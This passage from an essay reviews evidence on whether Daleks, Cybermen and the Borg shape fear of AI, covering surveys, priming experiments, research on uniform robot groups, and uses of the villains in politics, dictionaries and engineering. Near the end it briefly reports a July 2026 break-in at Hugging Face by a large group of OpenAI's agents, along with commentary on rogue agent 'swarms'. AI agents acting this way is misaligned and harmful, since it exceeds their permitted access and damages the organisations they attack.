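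Nader and colleagues held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. They showed clips from *Terminator 2* and asked whether such a disaster was a reasonable worry. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and that person rejected the film's version of it. The participant expected an AI that was very clever in one way and extremely stupid in another, which would burn up the world by accident while trying to improve some product. The groups more often discussed bias, privacy and surveillance.

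### Whether people who watch more are more afraid

Older studies have conflicting results. Nisbett and Paul summarise an American survey by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, who found that almost one person in four reported fearing autonomous robots and AI. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to be afraid, and so were women, older people and those with less education or income. Liang and Lee suspected that the fear came from the threat to jobs. But Nisbett and Paul also cite a study by Riek and colleagues in which people who had watched more science fiction about robots liked robots better, whether the robots on screen were good or bad.

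Nader and colleagues found that people who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world, even though the popular theory depends most on that link. They were more likely to believe that it could replace human jobs, but so were people who got their information from the news.

People's views of AI did differ according to whether they found it realistic on screen. Among those who did, 24% thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who didn't. The gap is small, but Nader and colleagues report it as statistically significant. Those who found AI on screen realistic were also much more optimistic about its future, and less likely to think it could take jobs or spy on people. The influence could run in either direction, since people who already expect a machine takeover will find *The Terminator*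 more plausible.

Brewer and colleagues have the strongest of these designs because they surveyed the same people twice. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 in March 2020, then reinterviewed 1,205 of the 1,936 respondents about six months later. They also asked how often people watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about technology. They adjusted for age, sex, education, politics, religion and several other differences.

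Watching science fiction did not predict initial support for AI or later changes in that support. Each step up in viewing, such as from a few times a month to a few times a week, was associated with a change of 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Following technology news was associated with growing support, by 0.10 points per step.

The pattern changed when the researchers looked at combinations of these habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support for AI was higher for regular science fiction viewers (2.89) than for those who never watched it (2.30). Among science fiction fans, predicted support was lower for those who regularly talked about technology with friends (1.77) than for those who never did (2.65).

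Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news coverage in 2020 made friendly fictional machines seem more believable, while frightening ones were better topics of conversation. If they are right, the first effect might disappear or reverse when coverage becomes unfavourable. The combined effects were also small, explaining less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes.

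The most recent evidence, and the most relevant to the Cybermen, comes from a February 2024 online survey of 1,015 American adults about technologies that don't yet exist. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was 0.31 points higher for each step up in viewing, so a near-daily viewer would score almost a full point above someone who hardly watched. Support for terraforming, or making other planets habitable, was also higher, by 0.16 points per step. How much television people watched overall made no consistent difference.

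This result deserves more weight than the older ones on the fear of losing one's body to a machine. Stories about the Cybermen and the Borg, like many episodes of *Black Mirror*, present putting a person into a machine as a danger, yet the regular audience for such stories is keener on the idea than other people are. A frightening story can still make a technology look exciting. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality, helped to create enthusiasm for the technology. But the 2024 survey didn't cover support for AI, and each person answered it only once, so it can't show whether the viewing or the enthusiasm came first.

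### Why these figures can't settle the matter

Statistical adjustments can't account for everything that makes someone enjoy both *Star Trek* and new gadgets. Interviewing the same people twice, as Brewer and colleagues did, helps with this. But they looked for changes over six months in 2020, so a fear that an adult had carried since watching Daleks as a child would already have been present at the first interview and would not have shown up as a change.

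The surveys also count all science fiction together. Somebody who watches *The Next Generation* may see Data save the ship one week and the Borg attack it the next, and both episodes count equally as viewing. If one made people trust machines and the other made them afraid, the two effects could cancel out in the average. Brewer and colleagues suggest the mixture of menacing and friendly portrayals as a possible reason for their null result.

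The influence of these stories is also hard to measure because most people have seen some of them. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of people said they had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. People can also recognise a Dalek from a toy or a newspaper cartoon without having watched *Doctor Who*. Comparing heavy viewers with light viewers measures only the effect of watching more, so it would miss an influence that had reached everybody.

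No survey described here asked about the Daleks, the Cybermen or the Borg by name. A researcher could show people a picture of each villain and ask whether they recognise it, have watched it, and think anything alive is inside it. The last question matters most, because someone who takes a Dalek for a robot may connect it with AI even though its makers did not.

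## What experiments show about stories and about groups of machines

Experimenters have found little sign that frightening stories make the general public more afraid of real machines, but they have found that robots which look and act alike can seem threatening. None of the experiments described here used a Dalek, a Cyberman or a Borg drone, so both findings are only indirect evidence about these villains. Still, experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than surveys because they assign participants at random.

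### The phrase "killer robots"

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a person making the decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations, wants to ban these weapons, and critics accused it of using its name to scare people. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested the accusation soon after the campaign launched in 2013 and reported the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics.

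Carpenter surveyed 1,000 US citizens through YouGov about how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Half read a question in dry military language about "weapons", and the other half read about "lethal robots". Another question described the campaign as opposing either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% opposed them strongly.

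With 500 people answering each version, a gap of about six percentage points can easily arise by chance, so the test could have missed a small effect. It could not have missed one large enough to explain why most Americans opposed the weapons.

A reader of the blog worried that such a comic-book name would make people take the weapons less seriously. Carpenter had considered this too and found no sign of it, though the phrase may have alarmed about as many people as it amused. A bigger limitation is that both versions described a machine deciding whom to kill, which could remind anyone who has seen *The Terminator* of the film, with or without the word "robot".

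### Reminders of films

Carpenter and Kevin Young, a colleague at Amherst, published a fuller experiment in 2018 and described it for Good Authority, a political science website. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and franchises, several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had just been reminded of fictional robots when they gave their opinions on the weapons. Psychologists call this kind of reminder priming.

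The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. Young and Carpenter again found that the "killer robots" label made no difference, even after they adjusted for other influences. This may not be independent confirmation, because the two accounts could be based on the same thousand people.

The people who had seen the most science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and more strongly still if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but give no figures for it in the article, and they found it only among the most devoted fans.

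The researchers didn't assign anyone to be a fan, so, as in a survey, something else about the fans could explain their greater opposition. The extra effect of the reminder is better evidence, because the order of the questions was random, but it comes from a small part of the sample. If a fifth of the people counted as devoted fans, there would be only about 100 in each group, and chance alone could produce a gap of 14 percentage points. The result also needn't conflict with Brewer and colleagues, who found no link between watching science fiction and support for AI in general. *The Terminator* is about machines that kill people, so it has more to do with weapons than with most uses of AI.

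Young and Carpenter conclude that the public's opposition comes mainly from the weapons themselves. When they asked people to explain their fears, only a few mentioned science fiction, and the rest gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. Their answers are fairly good evidence of what people think their reasons are. But reminding people of films only brings to mind what they already know. Someone who learned from the Daleks at the age of six that an armed machine can't be trusted would oppose autonomous weapons with or without the reminder. The experiment shows that thinking about films just beforehand doesn't change most people's answers, but it doesn't show where those answers came from.

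### A whole film and a two-week wait

Very few experimenters have shown people an entire science fiction story and then asked about real technology. Appel, Krause and colleagues did so in *Meaning Through Fiction* with 56 students (41 women, average age 21). They randomly assigned 29 to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The films are about the same length, and the students found them equally absorbing.

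Afterwards the students answered three sets of questions on five-point scales, about how clear an idea they had of what a humanlike robot could do for elderly people, how well such robots fitted their principles and sense of themselves, and whether they would use one. Those who had watched *Robot and Frank* scored one point higher on clarity, but only 0.16 points higher on willingness to use a robot, a difference indistinguishable from zero. About sixteen days later the students answered the same questions online, and the differences were nearly the same, at 0.97 and 0.12 points.

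Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more personal connection to the robots, and each point of connection went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one. The indirect effect was 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.70. The total effect was only about half of that, so something else about the film must have worked against it. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a new technology can also put people off.

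The indirect effect is weaker evidence than the interval suggests. The researchers randomly assigned the film but not the clarity or the sense of connection, so people who already liked the idea of robot carers may have scored high on everything. Some of the questions are also very similar. One item on connection asks whether people are reluctant to imagine robots that support the elderly, and one on willingness asks whether they could imagine using such a robot themselves. The experiment does establish that the film taught students what a service robot might do, and that they still remembered two weeks later.

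The film is about a likeable robot, and Appel and colleagues warn that a story that presents technology as the dangerous result of human arrogance might have the opposite effect. They also describe an earlier experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015), in which some people read a short story about a robot and others read a leaflet about it that told no story. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie, and the difference depended on how humanlike they judged it to be. So a story can make a robot less frightening than a plain description does, at least if the robot doesn't attack anyone in it.

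The setting may also matter. Appel and colleagues cite work by Rapp and others, who found that people use information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than information from ordinary ones. *Robot and Frank* takes place in the near future and is about looking after an old man. A Borg cube several centuries from now is much easier to separate from real life, so a result from this film may overstate the effect of a Borg episode.

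People also see real robots on screen. Küster and colleagues (2020) found in *I saw it on YouTube* that exposure to advanced robots significantly influenced attitudes towards future artificial intelligence. Anyone measuring the influence of fiction now has to separate it from that of videos of real robots, which didn't exist when the Daleks or the Borg first appeared.

Dystopian stories, which are set in oppressive or ruined societies, can change people's political opinions. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which such stories consistently made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories didn't reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, though many commentators had assumed they would.

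Jones and Paris's result suggests that viewers could take a different lesson from these villains, although the research wasn't about attitudes to machines. In *The Next Generation* and *Doctor Who*, people often fight back against an enemy they can't reason with. Viewers might come away feeling more strongly about resisting tyranny but with the same opinion of computers, and a researcher who asked only about AI would then record no effect.

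### Seeing a group as one thing

The Daleks, the Cybermen and the Borg may frighten people through their members' similar looks or behaviour as well as through their stories. Psychologists have studied how people react to groups whose members look or behave alike, including groups of real robots.

They call this entitativity, the degree to which a group looks like a single unit to observers. Abrams and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020), in *I–C–E Framework*, trace the word to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who applied principles that explain how we see objects to groups of people. We tend to see things as belonging together if they are close together, resemble one another or move in the same direction, like birds in a flock. Entitativity differs from cohesion, which is how united a group actually is. An outsider can't see what the members feel about one another, so a group of strangers in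 matching uniforms may look more united than it is.

People rate families and sports teams among the most group-like collections of individuals, and queues at a bank among the least. Abrams and Rosenthal-von der Pütten describe experiments with cartoon aliens, some of which looked alike while others moved in time with one another. Looking alike and moving together made the aliens seem like a unit to a similar degree, but for different reasons. People assumed that aliens that looked alike had the same character, and that those that moved together had the same goal.

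The villains use both cues, similar appearance and similar behaviour. The Daleks have one body shape and one harsh voice. The Borg drones look less alike, because Durinda Rice Wood gave each one different machinery, but they work together without visible discussion. A varied group can still look like a single unit if its members behave in the same way, which may be why the Borg were not harmed when Wood departed from the producers' wishes.

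*Data-Driven Modeling of Group Entitativity in Virtual Environments* (2018) summarises decades of work in which people acted with more hostility and fear towards groups than towards individuals. It lists uniform appearance, common movement and closeness as the visible causes of entitativity, the impression that a group is a single unit, and says that a group moving as one can make observers uneasy. *The Socially Invisible Robot* (2018) applied this to simulated robots. People compared pairs of videos and judged which group was friendlier, creepier, more unnerving or more comfortable to be near. Robots that moved at the same speed along similar paths seemed much more like a unit than those that moved at different speeds along varied paths.

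### Uniform robots in the United States and Japan

The experiment most relevant to the villains is in *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes* (Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues, 2017). It compared how people in the United States and Japan reacted to single robots, a diverse group of robots and a uniform group. A later paper, *Empathic Robot for Group Learning* (2019), describes the uniform robots as looking similar and sharing a goal.

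People viewed the uniform group of robots more negatively than single robots and found it more threatening than the diverse group. They were more willing to interact with a diverse group than with a single robot, so numbers alone didn't explain the negative reaction. They also thought the robots in a diverse group had more of a mind. The results were similar in Japan and the United States, although the researchers had expected they might differ because people in the two countries respond differently to groups and to signs of unity.

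The comparison doesn't show which kind of uniformity caused the unease. Researchers can make robots seem like a unit by giving them similar bodies, names or behaviour, but if they use several of these at once, they can't separate the effects. The Daleks' shared grating voice might cause more unease than their matching casings.

Another experiment comes closer to the idea of a hive mind. In *You Had Me at Hello*, Bejarano, Reig and colleagues showed 166 people short animations of three robots introducing themselves from behind a help desk. Each person saw seven of the 42 versions. In some, the robots spoke in unison, said "we" or shared a name and voice, while in others each robot had its own name and voice. Participants then described who or what they thought they were dealing with.

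In 586 of the 1,112 responses, people described a single mind or identity behind several bodies. One participant wrote that "Riley is the mind behind the three, interconnected units." In 542, they described a separate mind for each body, and some responses contained both ideas. The proportions partly reflect which versions the researchers chose to show, but people evidently need very little prompting to see one mind in several machines. The Borg's layered voice and their use of "we" are much stronger versions of the same cues.

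People who see a shared mind in machines do not necessarily fear it, but Bejarano and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some users felt uncomfortable when a robot's mind and body didn't match in the usual human way, even if the arrangement was more efficient.

### Whose side the robots are on

Three years after the "threatening flocks" study, a team that included two of the same researchers got what looks like the opposite result. The more people saw robots as a united group, the more positively they responded to them. Fraune, Oisted and colleagues (2020) reported this in *Effects of robot-human versus robot-robot behavior and entitativity on anthropomorphism*. They showed videos of robots to 630 people in the United States and Japan, and in a second study they had 71 Americans sort boxes in a team with two robots.

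The researchers explain the difference with the phrase "in these cooperative contexts". A close-knit group seems like a good team when it is helping you, but a possible threat when you don't know its intentions. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in method. In 2017 the researchers presented uniform and diverse groups. In 2020 they varied how sociably the robots behaved and measured how united people thought the robots were. People in the 2020 work may have been readier to see the robots as a team because they already liked them, rather than liking them because they seemed united.

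A separate experiment gives better evidence that sides matter. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, put 81 students into teams of two people and two robots, which competed to guess the prices of household goods. After each round, one member of the winning team gave every player a blast of noise, and no two players could get the same volume. The experimenter told the students that the noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as for people, and a chart showed them the volume at which sound becomes painful. (The real blasts stayed at safe levels, and the computer had fixed the results of the game.)

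The students treated their own team better than the other team, and people better than robots. The preference for their own team was stronger, so they treated robots on their own team better than people on the other team. Some of the robots had heads and arms and spoke English, and the rest were round, wheeled machines that beeped. Fraune found that people reacted to the humanlike robots more as they reacted to other people than they did to the beeping machines.

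*Doctor Who* and *Star Trek* nearly always make the machine collective the enemy, which is when its unity should be most alarming. One exception is Jurati's voluntary collective in *Picard*, which sides with the Federation. The experiments suggest that viewers' reactions would also depend on whether the collective was on their side.

Much of this evidence comes from researchers who work closely together. Indiana University's *group effects in human robot interaction* lists about fifteen publications since 2012, and Marlena Fraune and Selma Šabanović co-wrote most of them. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but they would be much more secure if an unconnected laboratory replicated the 2017 experiment.

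### Groups without bodies

The robots in these experiments have bodies that people can compare, but AI agents are software, so people can't see a crowd of them. Recent experiments have put people into groups with AI agents to study what the groups do, not whether anybody is afraid.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) recruited 127 people from Chinese universities for a task in which partners gradually agree on how to describe abstract shapes. AI agents made up between none and three quarters of each group. Only six people took part at the highest share, too few to say much about how it feels to be outnumbered. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) had 240 people choose between roads for forty rounds. They played in 24 groups of twenty, each with five, ten or fifteen AI agents. They knew that some players were AI, but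 not how many or which ones.

The road experiment's main finding was that agents and people responded differently to the same warning. A set of agents can therefore behave alike and differently from people. But participants who don't know which players are agents can't see a uniform group, so they have no reason to find one threatening. If entitativity explains part of the fear of machine collectives, that part should depend on what people can see, and could be missing even where many real agents are at work.

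Agreement among agents might also mislead people rather than frighten them. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats it as something that can distort judgement. Somebody who hears the same answer from five agents may trust it too readily, without realising that all five could be running on the same model and making the same mistake.

### An older source of fear

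The robot experiments suggest that people may find uniform groups threatening anyway, in which case the villains' designers made use of an existing fear rather than creating it. People react in a similar way to united groups of human beings, such as an approaching army, and they probably did not learn this from television. Terry Nation himself explained the Daleks by reference to the Nazis, who also marched in step and wore uniforms.

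Raymond Cusick's story about the first Dalek rehearsals fits this explanation. The children who ran out of the studio screaming had never seen a Dalek on television, because none had appeared yet. But Cusick told the story almost forty years later, and the children may have been frightened by the noise, or by watching friendly adults disappear into metal casings, rather than by several identical machines.

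One objection to the rival explanation is that everyone who took part in the 2017 experiment had grown up in a world full of robot films, and might have learned from them that identical robots are dangerous. The similar results in the United States and Japan are weak evidence against the influence of any one series, and weaker evidence against the influence of science fiction as a whole. The similar reaction to human groups is harder to explain by robot films.

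The two explanations can also both be true. Viewers might already dislike uniform groups, and the villains might then attach that dislike to machines and give it a name and a picture. The explanations could be tested by comparing fans with people who have never watched either series. Those people should find a row of identical robots less threatening than fans do if the villains taught the fear, and just as threatening if the fear is older.

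Entitativity explains only the fear of a group. It does not explain the fear of a single very powerful computer such as WOTAN, or the fear of losing a job to a machine, which people mention more often when they talk about AI.

### What an experiment with the Borg would need

An experiment to test whether watching a Borg episode makes people worry about AI would need comparison episodes, because a Borg episode combines a frightening group, machinery in human bodies and an hour of suspense. The comparison episodes would need to have some of these things without the others, and *The Next Generation* has such episodes.

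| What people would watch | Villains act as one | Villains are part machine or artificial |
|---|---|---|
| "The Best of Both Worlds", with the Borg | Yes | Yes |
| "Conspiracy", with parasites that control officers | Yes | No |
| "Datalore", with the malicious android Lore | No | Yes |
| An equally tense episode with a human villain | No | No |

The Borg's machinery would be irrelevant if the parasites raised people's fear of AI as much as the Borg did, and the collective would be irrelevant if Lore did. The experimenter would want several episodes of each kind, since one episode might have a stronger effect just because it was better television. *Doctor Who* would need its own set, with *The War Machines* as the story about a computer.

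The questions would have to cover language models, groups of AI agents, medical implants and robots separately, and should also cover whether the drones are alive. It would help to ask them some weeks before the viewing, mixed with questions on other topics so that nobody guesses the purpose, and again straight afterwards and several months later.

The sample would have to be much larger than 56. If answers varied as much as they did in the *Robot and Frank* experiment, a study would need about 340 people for each episode to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. It would need about four times as many to detect a difference of 0.1 points. Effects of that size are realistic, judging by the survey results on science fiction viewing.

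Finding people who don't already know the Borg would be harder. Appel and colleagues chose little-known films and still had to exclude six of their 65 recruits because they had seen or heard of one of them. A study using the Borg or the Daleks might have to exclude almost everyone in Britain or the United States, and the few people left would be unusual. A researcher could instead recruit people in countries where neither series was widely shown, or study young children, with their parents' permission and a less gruesome episode.

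Even this would not measure the effect of growing up with the villains. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to watch *Doctor Who* for twenty years, but differences in broadcasting schedules may have come close to random assignment. If some areas of the United States got the series years before others for reasons unrelated to local opinion, such as a public television station's budget, a researcher could compare how people who grew up in the earlier and later areas view AI today.

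## How the images are used in politics, the press and engineering

People who use these villains as figures of speech are mostly complaining about other people. In print, "Dalek" usually means someone with a harsh voice who gives orders, and "the Borg" a company that nobody can avoid. Comparisons with AI are harder to find, and writers who want a frightening machine still tend to choose the Terminator.

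### Daleks at the BBC

On 27 August 1993 the playwright Dennis Potter opened the Edinburgh television festival with its annual MacTaggart lecture. He called it "Occupying Powers", according to the BFI's *Dennis Potter in Edinburgh*. He attacked the BBC's director-general, John Birt, and its chairman, Marmaduke Hussey. He said nobody could make "a pair of croak-voiced Daleks appear benevolent" by putting one in an Armani suit and calling the other Marmaduke.

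The Independent's *Dramatist rounds on Birt regime* reports Potter as saying in the lecture that many of the BBC's staff could scarcely understand the concepts of "the new management culture". He thought Birt must have swallowed the kind of manual that the government was forcing on British Rail and British Coal before privatising them. Potter was attacking a style of management and its language, and the report doesn't mention computers. His Daleks resemble the ones Terry Nation described to Starburst as the blank face of authority. Potter also conceded that some of the staff resented being asked to get out of bed in the morning, and that the BBC of 1965 had kept "a bureaucrat in every cupboard".

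Birt told the same festival the next day that he didn't recognise the description, as The Independent reported. Two years later Rhys Williams was still quoting the insult in that newspaper, but as "croaked-voice Dalek in an Armani suit", and he applied all of it to Birt, leaving out Hussey. A misquotation like this is quite good evidence that an image has caught on, because it suggests that people were repeating the line from memory.

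Terry Nation, who created the Daleks, said he treasured their entry in the *Oxford English Dictionary* more than any other reward they brought him. Scoones (1991), a fan, checked the dictionaries and copied out what he found in *The Dalek Invasion of the Dictionary*. The 1986 Collins dictionary describes Daleks as aggressive, mobile and given to "rasping staccato speech". The 1989 Oxford dictionary notes that people also use the word allusively, and quotes a 1969 novel by C. Hodder Williams in which a character asks under what new law somebody proposes to enforce a regime, "Or have you hired the Daleks?"

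The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *dalek* adds a similar example from Sophie Hannah's novel *The Carrier* (2013). A man named Waterhouse orders the narrator to explain something, and the narrator thinks, "Half man, half Dalek." All three examples, which span more than forty years, describe people who expect obedience.

The Oxford entry also defines a Dalek as "a type of robot", which is wrong. Collins has the more careful "robot-like", and the science fiction dictionary has "alien mutants in mobile armoured casings". Lexicographers usually work from examples of how people use a word, so Oxford's mistake may well have been a common one, though it could also have come from a single editor who hadn't watched the programme.

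Other uses refer to the Daleks' casing. In 1986 *New Scientist* joked that robot guards would never entirely replace human ones because, "Like Daleks, they have trouble with stairs." This direct comparison with real machines makes both seem less threatening. Dictionary.com's entry for *Dalek* quotes a BBC report about a machine that presses magnesium tablets and happens to look like a Dalek.

The people in these examples borrowed the word "Dalek" mainly for the creatures' voice, shape and trouble with stairs. Those features may not explain why the Daleks are frightening in the programme. The University of Cambridge's *Ex-tra-po-late: moral philosophy and the Daleks* describes the intellectual historian Robin Bunce's argument that they frighten people because they offer a moral lesson in what it means to be human, not because of their strange look and electronic voices.

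### A line older than the Borg

"Resistance is futile" was a stock line for villains long before the Borg used it. An editorial in Technology and Society traces the exact words to "Monsters of Moyen", a 1930 story by Arthur J. Burks, in which the enemy's disembodied voice asks a group of government men whether they are satisfied that resistance is futile. In the late 1970s, a character in the television series *Space: 1999* says it under pressure from her captors. The editorial also cites a Cyberman episode of 1983, though the title it gives doesn't match any *Doctor Who* story.

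Close variants of "Resistance is futile" also predate the Borg. In 1965 a *Doctor Who* villain told its captives, "Your struggles are futile." In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979), a young guard shouts "Resistance is useless!" at two prisoners because it was the first phrase he learnt when he joined up. Adams could expect readers to find the phrase worn out more than ten years before Locutus said his version to Riker.

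The editorial says that the Borg's phrase "resistance is futile" has become synonymous with the adoption of new technology, and it objects to the attitude behind the phrase. It argues that if a product is inevitable, anybody who points out the harm it might do is merely in the way. Its counterexample is the trade unions, which grew up inside the Industrial Revolution and still managed to challenge the people who ran it. It blames multinational companies "acting as a single entity" and the marketing that keeps consumers upgrading. It also expresses concern about people merging with machines, but treats this as something that companies sell and customers could refuse.

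"Resistance is futile" is so well known that it can also lose its connection with *Star Trek*. In 2018 the Welsh rock band Manic Street Preachers used it as an album title, and the conservative American commentator Ann Coulter used it in the title of a book about President Trump's opponents. Many of those opponents called themselves the resistance, so her title makes sense to readers who have never heard of the Borg.

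Critics of technology diagnose people with a *borg complex*, which Word Spy defines as the belief that some technology's progress or universal adoption is inevitable, so resisting it is futile. In Word Spy's examples from 2012 and 2013, the people with the complex are writers and pundits. The critic quoted from 2012 complains that the Borg's message loses its "cool, malevolent indifference" when humans deliver it and just sounds condescending. Strictly, nobody can be malevolent and indifferent about the same thing, but the phrase probably reflects fairly well how people remembered the Borg by 2012, after so many rewrites.

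### Microsoft, Google and the Borg

The earliest example in Word Spy, from 2006, uses "Borg complex" differently. The writer says that Microsoft "epitomized the Borg complex" from the late 1980s to the turn of the century, meaning that it was the company everybody in the industry loved to hate. The writer argues that people in technology need a bogeyman to motivate them, and jokingly calls the feeling "Borg Love". The late 1980s is an early starting point for the comparison, because the Borg didn't appear until May 1989 and didn't threaten to assimilate anyone until the following year.

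A dominant company is a fairly good match for the Borg as Maurice Hurley first wrote them, because they wanted other people's technology and had no interest in the people. The scholar Coulter also compared the Borg with corporations, without basing the comparison on any particular firm. Neither Coulter's comparison nor the one with Microsoft treats the computer as the thing to fear, even though Microsoft's business was software.

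Google's engineers gave the name Borg to the software that decides which of the many thousands of machines in the company's data centres will run each job, and that restarts the job on another machine when one breaks down. Google described Borg publicly in 2015, after it had released Kubernetes, a related system that anyone can use. The working name for Kubernetes was Seven, after the former Borg drone Seven of Nine.

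The comparison is a good one. A Borg cube keeps working when part of it is destroyed, which makes it terrifying and hard to beat. The engineers made the same resilience a design goal because the computers that handle email also need to keep working when some of them fail.

Names like this limit what any collection of examples can prove. Someone who makes a Borg joke expects the listener to get it, so the joke is evidence that both know the image, but not that either fears it. An engineer can be fond of the Borg, and someone who has never seen *Star Trek* can be terrified of AI.

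### Who brings up the robots

Charli Carpenter, who tested whether the phrase "killer robots" sways opinion, also studied the campaign against autonomous weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading advocates at length and took part in key campaign events as an observer.

Carpenter was interested in what scholars call constitutive effects, the ways shared stories supply the words and categories people use to discuss a subject. Most experiments test whether a story changes people's opinions, but constitutive effects can matter even when nobody's opinion changes. For example, if everyone at a meeting thinks of an autonomous weapon as a walking metal soldier, they may spend little time discussing a missile that picks its own target.

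In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post ahead of a series about killer robots, Carpenter said that the media and independent bloggers, rather than the campaign's own organisations, were doing most of the science fiction framing. Two headlines in her article's references fit this: "Terminator or Robocop?", from *The Economist* in 2013, and "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots", a reference to the second *Terminator* film, with which a *Wall Street Journal* blog announced a United Nations meeting in 2014.

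The campaigners used science fiction too, though. The same list has two 2014 pieces by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, headlined "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" and "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". RoboCop is a murdered policeman whom a company rebuilds as a law-enforcement machine, so his story is much closer to the Cybermen's than to the Terminator's. A new Hollywood RoboCop film was in cinemas in 2014, so a campaigner looking for a cyborg that year didn't need *Doctor Who*.

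Carpenter also noticed that the references were often jokes. She suggested that the silliness makes arguments less ugly than they might otherwise be, and lets people who disagree about serious matters feel that they are all nerds together. If she is right, a joke about the Terminator may calm people during a tense negotiation.

Others take the influence of films more seriously. In *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says, "Pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking." The article's first example is, again, the Terminator.

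Roslynn Haynes, who studies the scientist in fiction, mentions the Daleks and Cybermen in Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, an extract from her 2017 book. She describes a recurring plot in which a master race of highly intelligent robots sets out to take over and wipe out humanity. Her examples include *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, the Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica*, and "the Cybermen and Daleks in *Doctor Who*". She writes that they all "play on, and exacerbate, such fears".

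Haynes, a scholar, makes nearly the whole popular claim here, but the statement has two weaknesses. It counts the Daleks and Cybermen as robots, as the Oxford dictionary did with the Daleks, and so merges the fear of losing one's body into the fear of a robot takeover. The word "exacerbate" also implies an effect on audiences, for which the extract gives no evidence, so "play on" would be easier to defend.

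### Cybermen among the implants

Researchers who design computers for people to use also borrow from science fiction. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from the main proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, for "science fiction" and its variant spellings. They found 83 papers, but in 31 of these the mention was trivial, such as a study participant who liked science fiction books. The remaining 52 were fewer than 1% of the papers searched, and only 21 of them named a particular work or author.

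Jordan and colleagues sorted the 52 papers by subject. Ten were about robots and AI, eight about changing or extending the human body, and the rest about design theory, new ways of controlling computers and general visions of the future. The Cybermen appear in the group on bodies, in a 2016 paper by Heffernan, Vetere and Chang on hobbyists who put devices under their own skin. The researchers noted that such devices were an old idea in fiction, and their examples included the "Cyber Men" of 1966 and *The Terminator*.

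So at least one group of engineers remembered the Cybermen for the subject Kit Pedler had in mind, spare parts for the body. Pedler was horrified by it, but Heffernan and colleagues mention the Cybermen as a colourful precedent for something people now do at home for fun.

The review also quotes a 2017 study of 22 people who had attended a match between a human and a machine at the board game Go. Asked what the term AI brought to mind, most participants talked about science fiction films. They named Skynet, HAL, Ultron from the *Avengers* films, the machines of *The Matrix* and the robot boy in *A.I.* The examples do not include the Borg, the Daleks or the Cybermen. The participants brought up fiction far more readily than respondents in the large surveys, perhaps because they had just watched a person play against a computer, but the names were much the same.

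The review's search depended on the words "science fiction", so it would have missed a paper that joked about the Borg without using that phrase. The search also dates from January 2018, before chatbots gave people a new reason to write about AI.

### Cults, tribes and swarms

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Writers who used comparisons in their headlines that autumn chose ones other than the Borg, which suggests that the Borg are not the obvious comparison for dangerous AI, even after an attack like this one.

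*The Hugging Face episode reveals cult-like behavior of AI agents* (Singham, 2026) compared the agents to a cult. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026), the psychologist Michael Morris suggested that rogue agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) kept the image of a swarm, and argued that making each model well behaved isn't enough because safety will also depend on the world the agents share.

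Cults and tribes are human groups with loyalties and shared beliefs, nearly the opposite of the Borg as Hurley imagined them. "Swarm" is closer, since he started from insects. But engineers have long used the word for groups of simple robots or programs, so its use doesn't necessarily come from television.

Three headlines are too few to show how often journalists mention the Borg. Measuring that would require searching a large newspaper archive for each villain's name alongside AI. The clearest direct comparison is in Surekha Davies's 2025 essay for Reactor, which likened the Borg's theft of knowledge to the way companies build language models. However, she was writing about a *Star Trek* episode for a science fiction website, so she was already discussing the Borg before she brought in AI.

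### A hive mind with good manners

The most prominent new hive mind on television is in *Pluribus*, which Vince Gilligan created for Apple TV in 2025. An alien transmission contains the code for a virus that joins almost everyone on Earth into one mind. People die in the process, mostly in accidents when the infection gives them seizures. About a dozen people are immune, including Carol, the main character. The joined people share every thought and memory and seem perfectly content. They are polite to Carol and try to give her whatever she asks for.

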